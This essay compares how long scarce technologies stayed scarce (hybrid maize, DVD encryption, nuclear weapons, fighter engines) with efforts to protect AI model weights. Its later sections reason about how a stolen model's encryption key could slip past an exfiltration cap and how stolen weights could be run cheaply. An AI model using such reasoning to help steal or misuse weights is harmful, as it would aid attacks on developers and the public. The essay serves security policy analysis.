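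Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributes most of the regional differences in adoption to profit. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each climate, and they began where they could sell the most seed. Parts of Iowa had hybrids on 10% of their maize land by 1936, but parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. Hybrids raised yields by 15% to 20% almost everywhere, which added more bushels on good land, so farmers there switched faster. Sutch, in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, gives more credit to the droughts of 1934 and 1936 for persuading farmers to try the new seed. By 1959 nearly all the maize in the main growing region was hybrid.

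Yearly sales of hybrid seed paid for a private breeding industry. American maize yields have risen from about 25 bushels an acre in the early 1930s to around 180, partly through breeding and partly through fertiliser and machinery. The industry has also become very concentrated, and Corteva and Bayer now supply the seed for more than 70% of US maize land. But they also supply the seed for about two-thirds of US soya, which is not a hybrid crop, so mergers and gene patents probably explain much of the concentration.

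The parent lines are as easy to copy as any other seed, so companies have to guard them much as an AI developer guards its weights. In 1994 an appeals court upheld an award of $46.7 million to Pioneer, now part of Corteva, against a rival that had built its own lines from Pioneer's secret ones. In 2011 a Pioneer employee found Mo Hailong, who worked for a Chinese seed company, digging in an Iowa field where Pioneer was growing parent seed. Mo later went to prison for conspiring to steal trade secrets. These thefts did not end farmers' dependence on seed companies, because the thieves were other seed companies that also wanted to sell new seed every year.

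Central supply meant that one flaw could affect most of the crop, much as a flaw in an AI model can affect every copy. By 1970 seed companies were using a single source of male-sterile plants in about 85% of American hybrid maize, because it saved them from removing pollen-bearing tassels by hand. It also made the maize vulnerable to a new strain of fungus, which destroyed about 15% of that year's crop. The companies went back to removing tassels and replaced most of the vulnerable seed within two years. They could do this quickly because farmers were going to buy new seed anyway. A developer that runs every copy of its model can similarly replace them all.

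Wheat, soya and cotton mostly pollinate themselves, which makes hybrids harder to produce. In 1998 the cotton-seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture patented another way to stop farmers from saving seed. They proposed adding genes that would let a crop grow normally but kill its seeds as they matured. Before selling the seed, the company would treat it with a chemical that switched the system on.

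Opponents called these "Terminator" seeds and argued that more than a billion people depended on saved seed, and that pollen from the new crops could make some of a neighbour's seed sterile. Supporters answered that companies would invest more in crops they could protect, and that sterility would stop engineered genes from spreading to wild plants. In October 1999 Monsanto, which was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised not to sell sterile seed. In May 2000 the member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments not approve field tests until there was adequate scientific data. The recommendation was not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention, but no company has sold such seeds.

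Seed companies have relied on patents and contracts instead. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an Indiana farmer had infringed Monsanto's patent by growing further crops from patented soya beans.

Farmers had to buy hybrid seed every year, but they got a bigger harvest in return. Sterile seed would also have made them buy every year, and the sterility itself offered them no benefit. Similarly, AI developers will probably find it easier to sell a lock that also protects the customer's privacy than one that works only as an off-switch.

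### DVDs

A DVD holds a film as a digital file, which a computer can copy perfectly unless the file is protected. When DVDs went on sale in Japan in late 1996, the studios relied on an encryption system called the Content Scramble System.

The studio encrypted the film with one key and encrypted that key with a second, the disc key. It then put about 400 copies of the disc key on the disc, each encrypted with a different player key. Every licensed manufacturer received a player key to build into its machines. The player used its own key to decrypt the disc key, then used the disc key to decrypt the film's key, and used that to decrypt the film.

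The manufacturers therefore had to hide a key in every DVD player, including those owned by people who wanted to copy films. In 1999 programmers discovered that Xing, an American software company, had hidden its key badly. That October a small group including Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, released DeCSS, a free program that removed the encryption.

The studios could have left Xing's key off new discs, but then Xing's honest customers could not have played them, and the key would still have unlocked discs already sold. The keys were also only 40 bits long, and the design had other weaknesses. Within weeks, a programmer named Frank Stevenson showed how an ordinary home computer could find a disc's key in under twenty seconds without any player key, so leaving out Xing's key would no longer have helped at all.

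The studios turned to the law. A 1998 American statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, bans tools for getting around copy protection. In 2000 a federal court in New York ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop posting DeCSS or linking to it. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003, and anyone who wanted the program could still find it. But the law kept respectable companies from selling DVD-copying programs. When RealNetworks began selling one in 2008, the studios sued, and a court blocked sales the following year.

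The studios did well despite losing their technical protection. DVD sales kept growing until the mid-2000s because most people found it easier to buy or rent a disc than to copy one. The studios also kept power over manufacturers, who still needed a licence to make players legally. To get one, manufacturers had to accept restrictions such as region codes, which stop a disc sold in one region from playing in another.

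The designers of Blu-ray, the next format, made it easier to revoke a compromised key. Hackers still extracted keys within a year, and they found more after the industry revoked those. Each change protected new films for a while but left older ones exposed.

A locked AI model on a customer's server is vulnerable in much the same way as a DVD in a player. In 2025, researchers extracted a signing key from one of Intel's server chips. But an AI developer has two advantages over the film studios. It might need to trust only a few thousand servers rather than many millions of players, and a decrypted model needs expensive hardware to run, unlike a decrypted film.

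### Nuclear weapons

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which people can store in a document or computer file and send to a stranger.

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that building nuclear weapons takes a good deal of tacit knowledge. Their study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with Los Alamos, the laboratory where American scientists designed the first bombs. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought the design would be easy once the country had enough plutonium, and the first plan for the laboratory had room for only 43 people. In less than three years it had a technical staff of about 3,000, mostly because the engineering problems were much harder than the physicists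 had expected.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who said a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried and failed to put what he knew into a secret textbook. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests and so had a reason to stress the importance of experience, but colleagues who supported a ban did not dispute that experience mattered.

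The third kind of evidence comes from the countries that followed the United States.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years taken | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Little known help with design |
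| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but little on design |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unclear |

The Soviet Union set out to copy the American plutonium bomb from a detailed description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. By his account, Soviet scientists still had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. British scientists who had helped to design the same bomb also tried to copy it, but none of them had worked on every part, and they eventually changed the design.

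Detailed plans did not make the work quick for later programmes either. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb that China had already tested, and Pakistan still took several years to master it. One official said that having a recipe does not mean "you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq began its programme in the mid-1970s and bought much of its equipment from Western companies, but it had no finished design by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people, along with an Israeli air raid in 1981 that destroyed Iraq's most likely source of plutonium.

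These histories do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. Every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which was a much larger job than designing the bomb. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors reached 45,000. Countries also differed in how much they spent and how urgently they worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and point out that the first test by each country after the United States seems to have succeeded. If the missing know-how had been a very high barrier, some of those tests should have failed.

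An American experiment in the 1960s also suggests that design was the easier part. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from public information. In under three years they produced a design that experts thought would work, though they did not have to build it.

Control over material has probably done more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Under a treaty that took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let international inspectors check their nuclear material. Enrichment plants and reactors are hard to build and fairly hard to hide, although Iraq ran a secret programme for years while it was under inspection. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) lists what a nuclear programme needs besides tacit knowledge, including material, processing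 plants, money and an institution able to run a huge construction project.

The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got around these controls. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with designs, a list of suppliers and some practical experience, and the country was enriching uranium within a few years. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. American and European authorities intercepted a shipload of parts bound for Libya in October 2003, and the network collapsed soon afterwards.

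Khan's customers got very different results. Libya bought thousands of components and a bomb design, but it had few engineers able to use them and no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003. Iran had far more engineers, but it did not announce that it had enriched uranium for reactor fuel until 2006, almost two decades after its first purchases. Khan's customers needed skilled people of their own to use the equipment and documents he shipped.

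The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, although the general in charge of the wartime project had expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty. Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly beyond the great powers. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today nine do. Many other countries could build them but have chosen not to, often because they have an ally's protection. The countries that already had nuclear weapons gained the most, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five of them as nuclear powers and asked all other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons.

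### Jet engines

China has had more money, engineers and access to foreign technology than any of Khan's customers, yet it has spent decades trying to match the best American and Russian fighter engines.

The blades in the hottest part of a modern fighter engine spin in gas that is hotter than the melting point of their metal. Manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal, with narrow channels inside for cooling air. An engineer who takes an engine apart can measure a blade and analyse its alloy, but won't learn from this how to cast thousands of them without hidden flaws.

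*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) lists the help China received. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to about fifty terabytes of data, including designs for stealth fighters. China had studied Rolls-Royce engines since the 1970s, Russian experts had trained Chinese workers to build Russian fighters, and most of the world's large engine makers had set up operations in China. China also spent about $22 billion developing its own fighter engine between 2010 and 2015.

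The results were poor for a long time. At one point Chinese engines for a copied Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty hours of flight, compared with every four hundred for the original. The engine intended for the J-20, China's first stealth fighter, exploded in a ground test in 2015. When four J-20s performed at the Zhuhai air show in 2018, three had Russian engines.

Rising powers used to catch up much faster. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which made existing battleships obsolete, and Germany matched it within three to five years. Gilli and Gilli attribute the slowdown to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. If each of 300,000 parts had a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a flight, at least one would fail on about 26% of flights. Most failures would be harmless, but with so many parts,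 a copy whose parts are only slightly worse than the original's can be much less reliable.

Even the country that invented a technology can lose the ability to make it. The United States stopped producing its F-22 stealth fighter in 2011, and a study six years later estimated that restarting production would cost about $10 billion. Some of that money would have gone to factories and suppliers rather than relearning old skills. A clearer example is Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. When officials wanted more, few records remained and almost everyone who had made it had retired or left. Relearning the process took about ten years and more than $90 million.

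The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) addresses the political scientist Robert Farley's objection that China might be behind the United States but was ahead of everybody else. Gilli and Gilli reply that second place can be worth little in air combat, because a small flaw may let the enemy see an aircraft first. This is a fair point about a war with the United States, but an imperfect stealth fighter could still be a great advantage against any other opponent.

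China has since made considerable progress. In *China's state media gives key details* (Li, 2026), a Chinese commentator says that the domestic engines first shown publicly on the J-20 in 2021 have more thrust and allow sustained supersonic flight. An upgraded J-20, the J-20A, flew at Zhuhai on 4 December 2026 in a rehearsal for this month's air show, and *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) says the J-20 fleet is growing at an impressive pace. *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (Lenta.ru, 2026) reports that China is also about to show a carrier-based fighter with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones.

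China originally wanted its most advanced engine, the WS-15, for the J-20. Jutarnji list's *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali* (2026) describes the main open question as the switch to this engine and how quickly it reaches combat units. Thrust is easier to demonstrate than durability, and outsiders cannot easily check how long the new engines last between overhauls.

Gilli and Gilli were right that espionage would not let China catch up quickly. China started its stealth fighter programme in the late 1990s and took more than twenty years to publicly show a J-20 with Chinese engines. But the expectation they cited in 2019 that China was unlikely to narrow the gap soon now looks too pessimistic.

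Western and Russian engine makers kept their customers during those years, and their governments kept some leverage. In 2025, during a trade dispute, the United States suspended sales of engine technology for China's C919 airliner. It lifted the suspension about a month later, after China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare-earth exports.

### Would a scarce AI model stay scarce?

| Technology | What was scarce | How long it stayed scarce | What ended or weakened the scarcity |
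|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid maize | Parent lines | About ninety years so far | Nothing yet, though rivals breed their own hybrids |
| DVDs | Player keys | Under three years | One badly hidden key, then a weak design |
| Nuclear weapons | Material and know-how | Four years against the Soviet Union, eighty against most countries | Large national programmes, helped by spies and smugglers |
| Jet engines | Manufacturing skill | More than twenty years against China | Long and expensive practice |

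Three of these four barriers lasted for decades against at least some of the people they were meant to stop, but that success rate is not typical, because people remember secrets that survived, such as how to make a fighter engine, better than the many that leaked. Hobbyists removed most of the copy protection on 1980s computer games soon after release, and hardly anyone now remembers it. The porcelain factory at Meissen in Saxony, founded in 1710, tried to keep its workers from leaving with the recipe, but one of them helped a rival in Vienna start production in 1719. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater left in 1789, having memorized the designs, and had a cotton mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

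The record may also make secrets look safer than they were, because spy services do not announce when they steal something useful. Both biases suggest that a new barrier around AI models would probably fail sooner than the table implies.

The barriers that lasted made every new user do something difficult or buy something physical. A country that wants a bomb needs its own fissile material, even if other countries already have bombs. With DVDs, one person had to find a five-byte secret, and then everyone else could use the result. The encryption key for a locked AI model might be 32 bytes long. A thief who already had the encrypted file would need only that key, which could be sent out in a few thousandths of a second even under the ten-kilobyte-per-second cap in the SL5 example.

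The comparison with bombs and engines is weakest for the model weights themselves. China still had decades of work to do after obtaining 50 terabytes of stolen aircraft designs. The same amount of storage could hold 25 finished models with a trillion weights each, all ready to run. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves note that a computer program is much easier to copy than to write.

A stolen model does not have to be a perfect copy. Rounding every weight to four bits usually leaves a model that works nearly as well, whereas an error of a tenth of a millimetre can ruin a jet engine part. The thief would also need to know how the model's layers fit together, but that description is normally stored with the weights, and free programs for running open-weight models already handle most of the other work of running it. Serving millions of customers cheaply takes more skill, but a thief who wants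 to use the model to break into a hospital's network does not need to do that.

Training a new leading model is closer to building an engine. When Meta trained the large language model OPT-175B in 2021 and 2022, its engineers published a logbook. Over about two months, they had to restart training by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures, and they repeatedly adjusted settings when the model stopped improving. Much of this required judgement about what to try next. The value of such experience may be one reason Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each in 2025.

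This know-how has not kept rivals away for long, since open-weight models trail closed ones by months rather than decades. One reason is that AI researchers can test an idea on a small model in a day, while an engine maker may wait months for a new part and then need to run it for hundreds of hours to find out whether it lasts. AI researchers also publish a great deal and often change employers, taking their know-how with them. California, where several of the leading labs are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

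The SL5 draft is mainly meant to protect models that can do AI research. If stolen, such a model might supply some of the know-how the thief lacks, whereas a captured jet engine cannot help anyone build the next one. As models get better at AI research, a developer can rely less on its staff's experience to keep a thief from catching up.

Advanced chips are a closer counterpart to nuclear material, and the United States already restricts them. But highly enriched uranium has few ordinary uses, so an inspector who finds 25 kilograms of it in the wrong place has good reason to be alarmed. Companies buy AI chips by the million for everyday work, and eight chips can run a model with a trillion weights. Chip controls can therefore slow the training of new models and limit how many instances run, but they will rarely stop someone from running one stolen copy.

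Another difference is that unused skills fade. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if countries gave up nuclear weapons and the designers retired, rebuilding the weapons would eventually take so much work that others might notice in time. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one factor that could make disarmament hard to reverse. If governments persuaded AI companies to stop training more capable models, the skill of training them might fade in the same way. But existing models would remain usable, because a weights file stored for twenty years would run as well as it did on the first day.
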